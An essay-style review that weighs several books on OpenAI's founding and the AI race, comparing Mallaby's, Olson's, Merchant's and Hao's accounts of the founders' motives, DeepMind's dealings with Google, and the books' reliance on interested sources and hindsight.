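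The founders' emails support his account of their motives. They wrote about Google and DeepMind in 2015, two years before Musk's message about China's AI plans. Mallaby himself has since made much the same point about treaties. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), he said that Chinese researchers and executives had raised AI safety with him unprompted, and that the United States had managed to negotiate with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. However, five countries already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the treaty is better evidence that governments can contain a race than that they can prevent one.

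Even if Musk and Altman started this race, there might have been one without them. Suppose, for illustration, that six other companies or rich individuals each had a 30% chance of starting a serious rival to DeepMind by 2020. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would have done so is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. A race can therefore be very likely even when no particular person is likely to start it. According to Digitopoly's review (2026), Mallaby's book documents how improbable the development of modern AI was. That is compatible with Mallaby's view that a race was coming. The founders could still have affected when it began and how fierce it became.

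### The most charitable verdict

Olson thinks it may have been inevitable that Altman and Hassabis would end up depending on big technology companies. She told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that she saw no "Machiavellian intent" in either man. Both wanted to use AGI to solve the world's problems, and both worried about corporate control. But building AI was so expensive that they needed partners who cared more about profit and growth.

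The comparison with DeepMind is the best part of her case. DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win independence from Google. They planned a "global interest corporation", overseen by people of high standing, and approached figures such as Barack Obama and Al Gore. OpenAI started out independent and still ended up closely tied to Microsoft. If two labs with such different structures both ended up tied to large technology companies, Altman's character is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

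This argument defends the founders' intentions better than their judgment. DeepMind had sold itself to Google partly because it needed money and computing power, so by 2015 OpenAI's founders had already seen what could happen to an idealistic AI lab. Olson also doesn't argue that OpenAI made the world safer. Researchers such as Andrew Critch, who credited ChatGPT with alerting the public to AI's dangers, make that more favourable judgment.

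### Was the mission a business tactic?

The journalist Brian Merchant is much less charitable in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power. In *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), he argues that OpenAI served a business purpose from the beginning. Google was far ahead, so Musk could gain by presenting its AI as dangerous and his own lab as the safe alternative. Altman gained a connection to Musk, one of the richest men in Silicon Valley.

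Merchant supports this by tracing OpenAI's language over time. The company's early announcements promised "safe" and widely shared AI. Its Charter then put AGI at the centre of the mission, and less than a year later OpenAI created its capped-profit company. AGI next appeared in the headline announcing Microsoft's first investment. Merchant also quotes an email in which Musk saw "a lot of value" in having the public root for the lab.

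The timing shows that talk of AGI was useful for raising money, but people may also talk about a sincere goal when they ask investors to fund it. The founders discussed safety and AGI in private emails too, where they weren't addressing customers. Merchant accepts that many at OpenAI believe in the risks, and he doesn't find much of a business plan. In 2019 Altman told an audience that OpenAI had "no idea" how it might earn revenue, and that it would build a generally intelligent system and ask it how.

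### How well do these books show what OpenAI caused?

These writers rely heavily on sources with something to gain or defend. Mallaby told Ferriss "I love Demis [Hassabis]" and described him to Mounk as the most "reassuring figure in the field". The Wire, an Indian news site, praised Mallaby's book but thought his admiration sometimes became advocacy and his portrait of Altman was less nuanced.

Two accounts leave opposite impressions of Hassabis. *Book Extract*, from Olson's *Supremacy*, describes how the OpenAI board member Reid Hoffman tried to arrange a dinner between Altman and Hassabis in 2017. Altman didn't like the idea because he thought Hassabis was uncooperative and seemed unconcerned about existential risk. Mallaby portrays Hassabis as having spent years seeking independent oversight of his own lab. Leaked papers that Mallaby obtained from DeepMind's negotiations with Google support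 his account on this point.

Olson's sources also complicate Mallaby's account that DeepMind looked down on OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees recalled that Hassabis emailed OpenAI's leaders to remind them that he could outbid them for staff, and that OpenAI's managers showed the emails to recruits as a sign that DeepMind took OpenAI seriously. These former employees may enjoy telling the story, but their memories suggest that the rivalry wasn't entirely one-sided.

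Hao had the least cooperation from OpenAI and wrote the harshest book. The company shut her out after she had already criticised it, so her opinion may explain her lack of access rather than the reverse. Her case therefore doesn't show that access made some authors kinder.

Hindsight is another problem. In 2021, Penguin's *Genius Makers* described Google as the likely leader in AI and OpenAI as a "confident upstart". ChatGPT made OpenAI's early decisions look far more important, so later authors had good reason to dwell on them and less reason to dwell on projects that seemed equally promising in 2018 but came to nothing. In 2009, DeepMind's Shane Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Mallaby told Ferriss that this prediction was "unbelievably spot on", although 2030 was still four years away. Digitopoly's reviewer pointed out that the books have too little hindsight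 about the most recent events.

Most of these authors also tell the story through a few men. Mallaby says he always looks for both a subject and a personality. Olson defends the approach by saying that people design technology and their choices shape it. That is true, but the approach can obscure causes other than individual people. Digitopoly's reviewer notes that Mallaby leaves out the US National Science Foundation, which gave Fei-Fei Li half a million dollars in 2009 when no one else would. Her collection of labelled images, ImageNet, helped Sutskever and his colleagues make their breakthrough in 2012. Merchant points to low interest rates, which made investors in the 2010s unusually willing to back ambitious companies without a plan for profit. If low interest rates mattered that much, an AI lab founded by someone else might also have found backers.

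The books cover least what other companies would have done without OpenAI. Olson's extract comes close, describing how Alec Radford, a young OpenAI researcher, first saw Google's transformer as a crushing blow. He and Sutskever then decided that Google had no big plans for it and used it to generate text. This is useful evidence that OpenAI saw an opportunity its larger rival was neglecting. But Google released BERT, its own transformer-based language model, four months after OpenAI's first GPT. Google was using the transformer mainly to understand text rather than write it. Interviews with the people who made that choice would be better evidence of how long it would have lasted than further interviews with OpenAI's staff.
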